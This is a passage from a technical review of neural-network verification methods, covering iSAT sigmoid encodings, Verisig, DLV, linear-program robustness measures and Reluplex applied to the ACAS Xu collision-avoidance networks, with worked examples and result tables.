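h₁ = 2a, h₂ = 3b, h₃ = h₁ − h₂, h₄ = −h₃, h₅ = exp(h₄), h₆ = 1 + h₅, h₆ · y = 1.

One neuron with two inputs adds six variables, and the equations of motion add hundreds. The solver also creates a true-or-false variable for every bound it derives, such as h₃ ≤ 1.7. The total reached 46,907 variables for one time step and 187,804 for three.

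Much of the propagation was redundant. Suppose u = x + w and w = x², and the range of x has just shrunk. If the solver updates u first, it has to update u again once w has changed. The formulas contained hundreds of constraints linked this way.

Some propagation would never end. For example, if y = x and x = y/2, with both variables starting in [0, 1], each pass halves the ranges without reaching the only solution, 0. iSAT3 therefore discards any new bound that improves too little on the old one. This leaves the intervals wider than necessary, so the solver has to split them more often.

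Working backward from outputs to inputs was especially hard, which Scheibler and colleagues attribute to the network's nested exponentials. The inverse of the sigmoid, ln(y/(1 − y)), is very steep near 0 and 1. An output between 0.990 and 0.999 corresponds to a weighted sum between 4.6 and 6.9, so an interval 0.009 wide becomes one 2.3 wide. A high value of one input can also offset a low value of another, which widens the range for each input further. The inputs to the second hidden layer are sigmoid outputs, so they always lie between 0 and 1. If the range deduced for one of them covers all of [0, 1], it gives no information about the layer before, and the solver has to split.

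### Five dedicated routines

Only the four parts of the state and the force matter from one time step to the next. For each of these five quantities, Scheibler and colleagues added a routine to iSAT3 that computes its interval directly, so the intermediate results no longer appear in the formula. One time step then needed 145 variables.

They tested two properties, with limits of 900 seconds and 8,000 megabytes of memory. The simple property concerned which states the system can reach from a given range, which mostly requires forward propagation. The complex one concerned whether the system can reach a particular set of states, which requires a lot of backward propagation.

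| Property | Time steps | Plain encoding (seconds) | Dedicated routines (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| simple | 1 | 2.07 | 0.34 |
| simple | 2 | 95.10 | 0.36 |
| simple | 3 | 660.12 | 0.40 |
| simple | 4 | over 900 | 0.43 |
| simple | 100 | out of memory | 5.94 |
| simple | 500 | out of memory | 75.32 |
| complex | 2 | 78.04 | 0.48 |
| complex | 3 | over 900 | 0.98 |
| complex | 10 | over 900 | 1.74 |

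The 500 steps cover ten seconds of motion. Standard double precision was too coarse because outward rounding widens every interval slightly and later operations magnify the excess. If intervals doubled in width at every step, for example, 500 steps would multiply a rounding error by 2⁵⁰⁰. Scheibler and colleagues used 128-bit precision for 100 steps and 1,024-bit precision for 500. Extra bits reduce the rounding error but not the overestimation inherent in interval arithmetic.

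Despite the speed-up, Scheibler and colleagues concluded that their method could handle only rather small numbers of steps and very basic safety properties. They checked 500 steps for the simple property, but at most 10 steps, or a fifth of a second, for the complex one.

### Turning the network into a differential equation

Engineers already had tools for analyzing machines that follow differential equations. With *Verisig*, Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania applied these tools to the network too.

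The sigmoid's slope depends only on its own value, since σ′ = σ(1 − σ). For a neuron with weighted sum z, let g(t) = σ(tz), where t is an artificial time. Then g(0) = 0.5, g(1) = σ(z), and

dg/dt = z · g · (1 − g).

If g starts at 0.5 and follows this equation for one unit of time, it ends at the neuron's output. For z = 2, that output is about 0.881.

A *hybrid system* has a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equations, and rules for jumping between them. Verisig gives each layer of the network its own mode. For a hidden layer of N neurons, N variables hold the weighted sums and stay constant, while another N follow the equation above. At t = 1 the system jumps to the next mode. The jump computes new weighted sums from the final values of the second set of variables, resets that set to 0.5 and sets t back to 0. A final mode computes the output. This hybrid system gives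 exactly the same output as the network. Verisig then joins it to the model of the machine and pauses that model's clock while the network's modes run.

The approximation comes in the next stage, where Flow*, an existing tool, computes a tube that contains every path the system can take from a set of starting states. It describes the tube with polynomials plus an error interval. The polynomials keep some of the dependence between variables that interval arithmetic loses. If the tube avoids all bad states, the property holds. The property may still hold if the tube includes a bad state, because the tube can be wide enough to include states the system never reaches.

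### A car on a hill and a drone

The first case study was Mountain Car, a standard test for programs that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning). To climb a hill, an underpowered car must first drive up the opposite slope to gain speed. It starts at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. It earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses 0.1u² points at each step, where u is the acceleration command. A controller is usually considered to have solved the task if it averages at least 90 points over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that their network, with two hidden layers of 16 sigmoids, would earn at least 90 points from every starting position.

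The network's actions varied so much with the starting position that the approximation errors became too large to verify the whole range at once. Ivanov and colleagues split the range into 13 pieces. Flow* proved the property for 12 of them, covering starts from −0.59 to −0.40, in about three hours in total. Flow* failed on the remaining piece, and they found that a car starting at −0.6 earned only 88 points. They suspect that training had included few starts near that end. A controller with this fault could still pass the usual test, which measures only the average score.

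In the second study, a network with two hidden layers of 20 hyperbolic tangent neurons steered a simulated four-rotor drone along a planned path. The drone started up to 5 centimetres off the path in each horizontal direction and had to stay within 0.32 metres of it for 30 steps. Flow* proved this for all 16 pieces of the starting region, taking 11 to 59 minutes for each. The network chose one of eight actions at each step, and when a range of states allowed more than one action, the tool had to follow each of them. The number of action sequences could therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps.

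To test how Verisig scales, Ivanov and colleagues trained Mountain Car networks with 2 to 10 layers of 16 to 128 neurons and analyzed them without the car. For comparison, they replaced each sigmoid with about 100 line segments and used a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver was faster than Verisig for small networks and for large ones with few layers, but its time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly because it repeats the same computation for each layer.

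The largest of these networks had more than a thousand neurons, compared with twenty in 2012, but the question was much narrower. The car's position varied only between −0.52 and −0.50, and its speed was fixed at zero. The tools also only had to compute a range for the output, not prove any property.

### Three ways to encode a sigmoid

Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, returned to the solver approach and compared three ways of giving a sigmoid y = σ(z) to iSAT:

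- The *approximating* encoding covers the curve with boxes 0.5 wide, much like those for the robot arm.
- The *compositional* encoding uses the exponential, as y · (1 + exp(−z)) = 1.
- The *dedicated* encoding adds a routine to the solver that propagates through the whole sigmoid at once.

Suppose z lies in [−1, 3] and y in [0.2, 0.9]. In the forward direction, the dedicated routine computes σ(−1) ≈ 0.269 and σ(3) ≈ 0.953, so y must lie in [0.269, 0.9]. In the backward direction, it computes σ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 2.197, so z must lie in [−1, 2.197]. These are the tightest possible ranges, apart from rounding. The compositional encoding needs several propagation steps for each sigmoid.

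The main test was a simplified train control system. A network takes a train's speed, its position and the position of the train ahead, and outputs whether to make an emergency stop. It should trigger the stop if halting 400 metres behind the other train would require braking harder than 0.7 metres per second squared. Grundt and colleagues trained 16 networks, with two to five hidden layers and 24 to 500 hidden neurons. They checked each one in four scenarios, with a limit of four hours per check.

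| Encoding | Checks finished, of 64 | Average time, counting timeouts as four hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| approximating | 26 | 2.67 hours |
| compositional | 32 | 2.15 hours |
| dedicated | 36 | 1.83 hours |

Many finished checks ended with iSAT returning a counterexample or a candidate solution rather than a proof. In one scenario, the trains were so close and the rear one so fast that braking was always right. The compositional and dedicated encodings proved two networks correct in this scenario, while the approximating encoding proved none. Grundt and colleagues suspect that the approximating encoding's boxes add too many true-or-false choices. However, their test covers only part of Pulina and Tacchella's method, because they never refined the boxes.

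A harder test was to prove that a network always brakes when the train is moving at 20 to 80 metres per second and the gap is at most 400 metres, a wide range of speeds and positions. The compositional encoding proved this for two of the 16 networks and the dedicated encoding for six, the largest of which had 200 hidden neurons, ten times the 2012 figure.

They also trained two networks to recognize handwritten digits, with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons, and checked local robustness around 20 images. Each pixel could change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each image required nine checks per network, one for each wrong digit, for a total of 360. The dedicated encoding proved 119 and the compositional one 118, and the rest timed out. The results are similar probably because the solved cases needed little splitting, so the choice of encoding mattered less.

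Before the harder tests, Grundt and colleagues had to fix how iSAT handled long sums. It arranged the terms in an unbalanced tree, which in the extreme case turns a sum of 784 pixel values into a chain of 783 additions, whereas a balanced tree needs only ten levels. Switching to balanced trees reduced both preparation and solving time on a test with simple sums.

They concluded that a dedicated routine is worth the programming effort only for activation functions that appear often. The compositional encoding lets iSAT handle many other functions without new code. They had not yet compared iSAT with other verifiers.

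### Whether an algorithm can always decide

Flow* and iSAT can both finish without an answer. The proof by Ivanov and colleagues that an algorithm can always decide for networks with one hidden layer removes the exponentials by a change of variable. Take one input x and two neurons, σ(x/2) and σ(−x/3), and let s = exp(−x/6) and r = 1/s. Since exp(−x/2) = s³ and exp(x/3) = r², the outputs h₁ and h₂ satisfy

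h₁(1 + s³) = 1, h₂(1 + r²) = 1, rs = 1.

Only polynomials remain, and Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about polynomials over the real numbers.

A neuron with bias b adds a constant factor exp(−b), and the ends of the input range become exponentials too. The proof requires all these constants to be rational. Taken literally, this condition excludes almost every network on a computer, because computers store biases as rational numbers and e raised to a non-zero rational power is irrational. Ivanov and colleagues consider the condition mild, since arbitrarily small changes to the network can satisfy it. The proof also looks easy to extend to the excluded networks. With rational biases and input bounds, all the constants are powers of a single number, e^(1/n) for some whole number n. This number is not a root of any non-zero polynomial with whole-number coefficients, so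 computing enough digits always determines the sign of such a polynomial at that number.

The change of variable no longer works with a second hidden layer, because that layer takes exponentials of h₁ and h₂, which already appear in the polynomial equations. For these networks, the proof that an algorithm exists depends on Schanuel's conjecture.

The difficult case is an exact tie between a network's true maximum and the limit in the property. Computing both to enough digits eventually shows which is larger if they differ, but no number of digits can show that they are equal. Schanuel's conjecture implies, roughly, that the only exact ties are those that follow from the ordinary rules for exponentials and algebra, so an algorithm could search for a proof of the tie while it computes digits. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) mentions a proof only of a weak version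 of the conjecture.

To show that a complete verifier would answer Tarski's question about exponentials, Isac and colleagues needed networks that can also use the hyperbolic tangent and a less common function, ln(1 + max(0, z)). With these, a property can express the logarithm, because for x between 0 and 1

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so such properties can also express products, and products make it possible to express every other statement the proof needs. Isac and colleagues could not remove the less common function from the proof. Networks with only sigmoids might therefore have a complete verifier even if the answer to Tarski's question is no.

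Exact ties no longer matter if the verifier may make a small error. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that finding a sigmoid network's largest output to within a given tolerance is NP-complete, as is exact verification of ReLU networks. The tool dReach also guarantees its results to within a tolerance, for hybrid systems, but Ivanov and colleagues found that it could not handle more than a few dozen variables. Verisig needs two variables for each neuron in a layer, so with dReach it is limited to layers of about a dozen neurons.

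## Two ways to reach larger networks with weaker guarantees, 2016

In 2016 the solvers for sigmoid networks could handle a few dozen neurons, while an image classifier can have hundreds of thousands. Two research groups scaled to image classifiers that year by searching only part of the neighbourhood around an image for counterexamples to local robustness. Any counterexample that either method finds is real, but if it finds none, one may still exist.

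### A linear program for one combination of phases

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, wanted to measure robustness rather than prove it. They defined the *pointwise robustness* ρ of a network at an input x\* as the distance to the nearest input with a different label, where distance means the largest change to any coordinate. For a set of images and a threshold ε, they then used two statistics:

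- The *adversarial frequency* is the share of images for which ρ ≤ ε.
- The *adversarial severity* is the average of ρ over those images, so a smaller number means a worse fault.

Computing ρ exactly would mean searching every combination of ReLU phases. Bastani and colleagues search only one. They run the network on x\*, note the phase of each ReLU and require it to stay there. With every phase fixed, a linear program can find the nearest input with a given wrong label ℓ:

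minimize ε subject to −ε ≤ xᵢ − x\*ᵢ ≤ ε for every coordinate i, the fixed phases, and score(ℓ) ≥ score(ℓ′) for every other label ℓ′.

To save time, they solve this only for the label with the second-highest score at x\*. They also start with just the equations, check which inequalities the solution violates, add those and solve again. On a digit classifier this reduced the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds, without changing the answer.

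Bastani and colleagues call the method a convex *restriction*, the opposite of a relaxation, because it searches only the linear region around x\*. Its estimate of ρ can therefore be too large but never too small. To justify searching this region, they cited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who had argued that the linear behaviour of networks causes adversarial examples, which would make the region a good place to look for them.

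### What the linear program misses

The restriction can leave out inputs near x\*, as it does in the two-ReLU network for y = |x|. For x\* = 0.1, the inputs within 0.5 run from −0.4 to 0.6. At x\*, the ReLU on x is active and the ReLU on −x is inactive. Fixing these phases requires x ≥ 0, so the linear program excludes the negative inputs.

For this network the omission does not affect ρ, because a negative input gives the same output as a positive input closer to x\*. Now suppose the second ReLU has an outgoing weight of 3, so that y = h₁ + 3h₂, and the label changes when y reaches 0.6. The linear program finds x = 0.6, at a distance of 0.5, but the nearest counterexample is x = −0.2, at a distance of 0.3. Anyone who took the result as a proof would wrongly conclude that the network is robust within 0.4.

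At x\* = 0 both ReLUs receive zero, so either phase fits. The rule of Bastani and colleagues assigns the same phase to every ReLU whose input is zero. If that phase is inactive, the constraints are x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0, which leave only x = 0, so the linear program cannot find a counterexample at any distance. Exact zeros should be rare in a trained network, but a ReLU whose input is close to zero can also put a boundary of the region close to x\*.

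The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists the method as sound but incomplete, because it considers only one linear piece of the network. As this report uses the term, the method is also unsound, because its estimate can be too high and it can therefore accept a false property.

### Results on two image networks

Bastani and colleagues tested LeNet, a network that recognizes handwritten digits, after replacing its sigmoids with ReLUs. They set ε to 20 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 and compared the linear program with the search method of Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who had discovered adversarial examples. Szegedy's search found counterexamples for 1.32 percent of the test images, and the linear program found them for 7.15 percent. Goodfellow's faster method, which takes one step of 20 in a direction given by the network's gradient, found one counterexample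 in 10,000 images.

They then added counterexamples to the training data and trained the network further, for two rounds.

| Version of LeNet | Adversarial frequency, older search | Adversarial frequency, linear program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| retrained on the older search's counterexamples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| retrained on the linear program's counterexamples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

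The second network is clearly more robust than the original when measured with the older search, but the linear program shows almost no improvement. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to one way of finding counterexamples. Their own network may have done the same, since its largest improvement also appears under the method that supplied its training examples.

The larger test used a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image took 10 to 15 seconds on an eight-core processor. The network labelled 91.31 percent of test images correctly, yet the method found a counterexample within the threshold for 61.5 percent of images, at an average distance of only 2.82 out of 255. Retraining lowered the frequency to 59.6 percent. Both frequencies are lower bounds, because the linear program finds only some counterexamples.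 They are strong evidence that the network is fragile, but the method cannot show that the other images are safe.

### A finite set of points

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016; final version 2017) kept all the phases and instead reduced the neighbourhood to a finite set of points. Its tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), starts at an image and applies small changes, called *manipulations*, that each move some coordinates up or down by a fixed step. DLV applies further manipulations to the results until it leaves the neighbourhood, and checks whether the label changes.

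If a finite check of this kind is exhaustive and finds no change of label, it proves that the whole continuous region contains no counterexample, provided that two conditions hold. First, the manipulations must cover the region. Each one spans a box with the old and new points at opposite corners, and every part of the region must lie in at least one box. Second, every manipulation must be *minimal*, meaning that no point inside its box has a label different from the labels at both ends.

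The second condition is the difficult one. Suppose a network computes y = |x| and assigns label A if y ≥ 0.2 and label B otherwise. Starting from x = 0.5 with a step of 1, the search reaches −0.5 and 1.5. All three points have label A, and the boxes between them cover the interval from −0.5 to 1.5. But inputs between −0.2 and 0.2 have label B, so the step from 0.5 to −0.5 is not minimal. Halving the step would reveal the change, but the three results do not indicate that a smaller step is necessary.

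Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical. They justify using points by arguing that digital images are discrete. If each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, no image lies between two neighbouring values, and a search in steps of 1 misses nothing. Such a search is finite but infeasible, because letting each of the 784 pixels in a small digit image change by at most one level gives about 10³⁷⁴ images.

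### From layer to layer

DLV therefore starts with coarse steps and refines them as it moves deeper into the network. In each new layer, it chooses a region of neuron values that covers the previous layer's region, and steps small enough that a sequence of them can reproduce each step in the previous layer. DLV uses the SMT solver Z3 to find these regions and steps. It also uses Z3 to work backward through the piecewise linear layers and find an input that produces a given set of hidden values. DLV then runs the network on that input to get its label. If no input produces those values, DLV discards them.

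Huang and colleagues illustrated the refinement with a small network that had two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. They trained it to decide whether a point lies above or below a curve, with more than 99 percent accuracy. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), DLV tested a grid of nine points with a spacing of 1. All nine had the same label, although the curve crossed the region, so the check in the input layer wrongly passed. In the first hidden layer, DLV varied two neurons in finer steps and found the change of label. The refinement worked here, but the check in the last layer could also wrongly pass if the tested points missed a change of label.

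To make the method practical, Huang and colleagues weakened it in three further ways:

- DLV varies only some neurons, choosing those whose values lie furthest from the layer's average.
- It divides these neurons into small groups, or *features*, and searches each group separately on the assumption that the groups are independent. With 150 neurons in groups of five, this replaces a problem of size 2¹⁵⁰ with 30 problems of size 2⁵. The search can miss a change of label that requires two groups to change together.
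- The steps in one layer need to reproduce those of the previous layer only approximately, because exact reproduction made the steps too small to search.

### Image networks with up to 138 million parameters

The experiments ran on a laptop. For the three networks below, DLV began in the first or second hidden layer and changed each chosen neuron's activation by up to 1 in either direction.

| Images | Weights and biases | Neurons varied, at most | Time to find a counterexample |
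| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 600,810 | 150 | up to several minutes |
| small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,250,858 | 500 | seconds to 20 minutes |
| large photographs (ImageNet) | 138,357,544 | 20,000 | not reported |

DLV took about 20 minutes to make a German traffic-sign network classify a stop sign as a speed limit of 30, and seconds to make it classify a speed limit of 80 as one of 30. The ImageNet network was VGG16, a 16-layer classifier. DLV changed its label for one street sign to "bird house" by altering 6,346 neurons in the second layer. For another street sign, DLV altered 20,000 of that layer's 3,211,264 neurons, about 0.6 percent, without changing the label, and reported the image safe.

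A test on 500 digit images shows how little such a report can mean. DLV found counterexamples for 52.3 percent of the images when it could vary at most 75 neurons, 79 percent with 150 neurons, and 98 percent with 450. The 450-neuron search must therefore have found counterexamples for almost all the images that had passed the 75-neuron search.

Network size is therefore a poor measure of the strength of a verification result. Pulina and Tacchella's robot-arm network had only three hidden neurons, but their proof covered every combination of joint angles within fixed ranges. The "safe" result for the street sign on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, covers only selected points near one image.

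### The dispute over what the methods prove

Katz and colleagues, whose solver Reluplex handled 300 ReLUs without fixing their phases in advance, criticized both methods. They wrote that the linear program avoids the problem of activation functions by staying in a region where no ReLU changes phase, and that it was unclear how to treat an input where a ReLU lies on the boundary between phases. They also wrote that an UNSAT answer from DLV holds only if the finite sets correctly represent the infinite ones, whereas Reluplex can guarantee that there are no irregularities between the points. Bunel and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison of verifiers for similar reasons.

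Bastani and colleagues had already stated that their estimate can only exaggerate robustness, so the criticism did not contradict them. Huang and colleagues replied in the published version of their paper, granting that Reluplex handles more general properties but pointing out that it supports only ReLUs and encodes the whole network at once. They doubted that it would scale to their digit network, which by their count has 630,016 ReLUs. They also thought the benefit of handling continuous regions "not yet clear", citing Goodfellow's argument that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples.

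The objection about scale was fair, but the one about continuous regions was weaker. Checking every whole-number pixel value would be enough for digital images, but DLV does not do this, and hidden neuron values do not lie on a whole-number grid. DLV's own nine-point example contains the kind of gap that Katz and colleagues described. Huang and colleagues also conceded that their verification takes time exponential in the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images.

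In *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* (2016), Lindsey Kuper, who had found the robot-arm property uninteresting, called DLV an exciting step forward because it handled much larger networks and a more interesting property. But Kuper questioned Huang and colleagues' assumption that a human would give every point in the region the same label, which they extend to the hidden layers. A person can judge whether two pictures show the same digit, but can hardly judge this from two lists of neuron values. Kuper also regretted that DLV can check only one input at a time, and noticed that some of its altered images looked obviously altered.

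### Closing the gaps between points

Members of the DLV group later replaced minimality with a condition on how fast the network's output can change. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) bounded this rate with a Lipschitz constant, as Zakrzewski had done for the fuel gauge. In the example with labels A and B, the output |x| changes no faster than x, so the constant is 1. At x = 0.5 the output is 0.3 above the limit of 0.2, which guarantees label A for every input within 0.3 of that point. Checking only 0.5 and −0.5 leaves the inputs between −0.2 and 0.2 unproved, so the calculation shows that the grid is too coarse. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) used the same kind of condition to compute lower and upper bounds on a network's output.

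Most common types of layer, including sigmoids and ReLUs, have a Lipschitz constant, but a tight one is difficult to estimate. Wu and colleagues therefore choose a grid spacing directly, and their guarantee holds if the spacing is small enough for the network's true constant. The full grid is still too large to search, so their tool, DeepGame, computes upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest counterexample and improves them for as long as it runs. Any counterexample gives an upper bound, but only the lower bound guarantees that a neighbourhood is safe.

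## Reluplex and the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, 2017

The two 2016 methods handled large image networks by leaving part of each neighbourhood unsearched. A year later, Katz and colleagues searched the entire input region of much smaller networks. Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to problems that contain ReLUs. It proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs, compared with twenty neurons in 2012.

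### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of ACAS X, a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). Its designers modeled an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action can lead to several next states with known probabilities. From this model they computed a score for every advisory in every state.

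Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list the seven variables that define a state in the resulting table: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states where the scores vary smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but this still left 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 gigabytes. Certified aircraft computers could hold a table of less than 120 megabytes, but not one this large, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

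Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the table, but it took too long to evaluate, so they trained 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and outputs five scores. Each has 13,305 weights and biases. Together the networks have about 600,000, compared with 600 million numbers in the table, and take up 2.4 megabytes.

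The network does not imitate the table exactly, and because the best two scores in a state are often nearly equal, a small error can change the advisory. When Julian and colleagues trained a network to minimize the ordinary squared error, it reproduced only 72 to 74 percent of the table's turn advisories. They then increased the penalty for errors that make the best advisory look worse or another one look better, which raised the figure to 90 to 94 percent. In millions of simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because it smooths out the jumps between the table's entries. It also produces an output for every input between those entries, and Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that those outputs are acceptable too.

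### The simplex method

The simplex method decides whether a set of linear equations has a solution in which every variable stays within given bounds. It assigns each variable a value so that all the equations hold, then corrects any out-of-bounds values one at a time, keeping the equations satisfied throughout.

Each equation has one variable alone on its left side. These are the *basic* variables, and the rest are *non-basic*. The method can change a non-basic variable directly, and the equations then determine the basic variables. To change a basic variable, it must first make that variable non-basic. It picks a non-basic variable that is in the same equation and still has room to move in a helpful direction, solves the equation for it, and substitutes the result into the other equations. This exchange of roles is a *pivot*.

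If all variables are within bounds, the answer is SAT. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can change to bring it closer to its bounds, the answer is UNSAT. Suppose s = p + q, where p and q lie in [0, 1] and s must be at least 3. Once p and q have both reached 1, s is 2 and cannot rise further, so no solution exists.

### Letting a ReLU be wrong for a while

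A ReLU is not a linear equation, because its output depends on its phase. General-purpose SMT solvers treat it as an "or" between its two phases and may have to try every combination of phases across the network. Katz and colleagues instead gave each ReLU two variables, z for its input and h for its output. z appears in the equations for the preceding layer, and h in those for the next. The simplex method treats z and h as independent, so h may temporarily differ from max(0, z).

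Once every variable is within its bounds, Reluplex looks for a ReLU whose input and output values are inconsistent and changes one to match the other. If this pushes other variables out of bounds, simplex steps repair those before Reluplex fixes another ReLU. Reluplex returns SAT only when all the bounds hold and every ReLU's input and output are consistent.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the network for y = |x|, asking whether an input in [0, 1] can give an output in [0.5, 1]. The two ReLUs have inputs z₁ = x and z₂ = −x and outputs h₁ and h₂, and y = h₁ + h₂. Three extra variables express these equations in the form that the simplex method needs:

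a₁ = z₁ − x, a₂ = z₂ + x, a₃ = y − h₁ − h₂.

Each of the three must equal 0, so its lower and upper bounds are both 0. At the start, all variables are 0.

| Step | x | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y | Still wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1. Raise y to its lower bound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ = 0.5 |
| 2. Pivot a₃ with h₁, return a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h₁ differs from max(0, z₁) |
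| 3. Raise z₁ to match h₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₁ = 0.5 |
| 4. Pivot a₁ with x, return a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₂ = 0.5 |
| 5. Pivot a₂ with z₂, return a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

In step 2, for example, the pivot turns the third equation into h₁ = y − h₂ − a₃, so lowering a₃ from 0.5 to 0 raises h₁ to 0.5. After step 5, the second ReLU has input −0.5 and output 0, which satisfies its constraint. Reluplex returns SAT with x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, without a case split on any ReLU's phase.

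The search can also loop. If step 2 had raised h₂ instead of h₁, step 3 would have raised z₂ to 0.5. Restoring z₂ = −x would then require either making x negative, which the bounds forbid, or returning z₂ to 0, which makes the second ReLU wrong again in the same way. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on that ReLU once the count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment.

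This rule also ensures that the search ends. In the worst case, Reluplex splits on every ReLU, and each resulting subproblem is an ordinary linear problem that the simplex method can decide. With exact arithmetic, Reluplex is therefore sound and complete.

### Tighter bounds and fewer splits

Most of the saving comes from ReLUs whose phase Reluplex can determine without splitting. In the example, x lies in [0, 1], so z₂ = −x cannot be positive, and the second ReLU must be inactive. If Reluplex deduced this at the start, it would avoid the circular search.

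Reluplex derives such bounds by applying interval arithmetic to the simplex equations. Each pivot rewrites the equations, so it may yield bounds that the original equations did not. Tightening takes time, and ordinary simplex programs use it sparingly, but in Reluplex each new bound may fix the phase of a ReLU and remove the need to split on it. Reluplex tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot, and those of all the basic variables every few thousand pivots. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the phases of all the others.

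Tightening can also raise a variable's lower bound above its upper bound. This contradiction means the current combination of phases is impossible, so Reluplex has to undo at least the latest split. Suppose it has made eight nested splits, and the contradiction follows from the first five. Changing the sixth, seventh or eighth cannot remove it, so Reluplex undoes all three at once and changes the phase it chose in the fifth. SAT solvers have long used this technique, known as *backjumping*.

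### Comparison with existing solvers

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. They used two of the ACAS Xu networks and eight simple queries, each of which tested whether a given output could reach a given value. Each solver had four hours per query.

| Solver | Queries solved, of 8 | Time for each solved query (seconds) |
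| --- | --- | --- |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on the three queries it solved, but according to its logs, it succeeded only when it did not need to split cases.

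The comparison has two weaknesses. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the comparison did not test how well the solvers could prove a property. The Gurobi encoding also used the same very large constant for every ReLU instead of computing bounds for each one. This makes the linear relaxation looser than necessary, which increases the need for splits.

The result for SMT solvers, however, has held up. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report in *PICID* that cvc5, the successor to CVC4, solved no ACAS Xu query within two hours.

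### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

The main experiment tested ten properties. Some apply to nearly all the networks and others to a single one.

| Property | Requirement | Result | Time (seconds) | Splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 networks proved, 4 timeouts | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 82,882 | 372,903 |
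| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved | 19,355 | 58,914 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | proved | 180,288 | 548,496 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timeout | – | – |
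| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | counterexample | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | proved | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | proved | 19,944 | 88,520 |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took more than four and a half days in total, averaging 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits per network. This was slow, but the number of splits was tiny compared with the roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible phase combinations of 300 ReLUs. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69 ReLUs, depending on the property, so Reluplex left most of the 300 unsplit.

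Reluplex's running time depended strongly on the size of the input region. It took about five minutes per network to check Property 4, which covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a narrow range of directions. Property 7 covers every distance, direction and speed in the network's operating range, and Reluplex could not prove or disprove it for even one network.

Reluplex found a real fault when checking Property 8: for one input, the network's advisory contradicted the original table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

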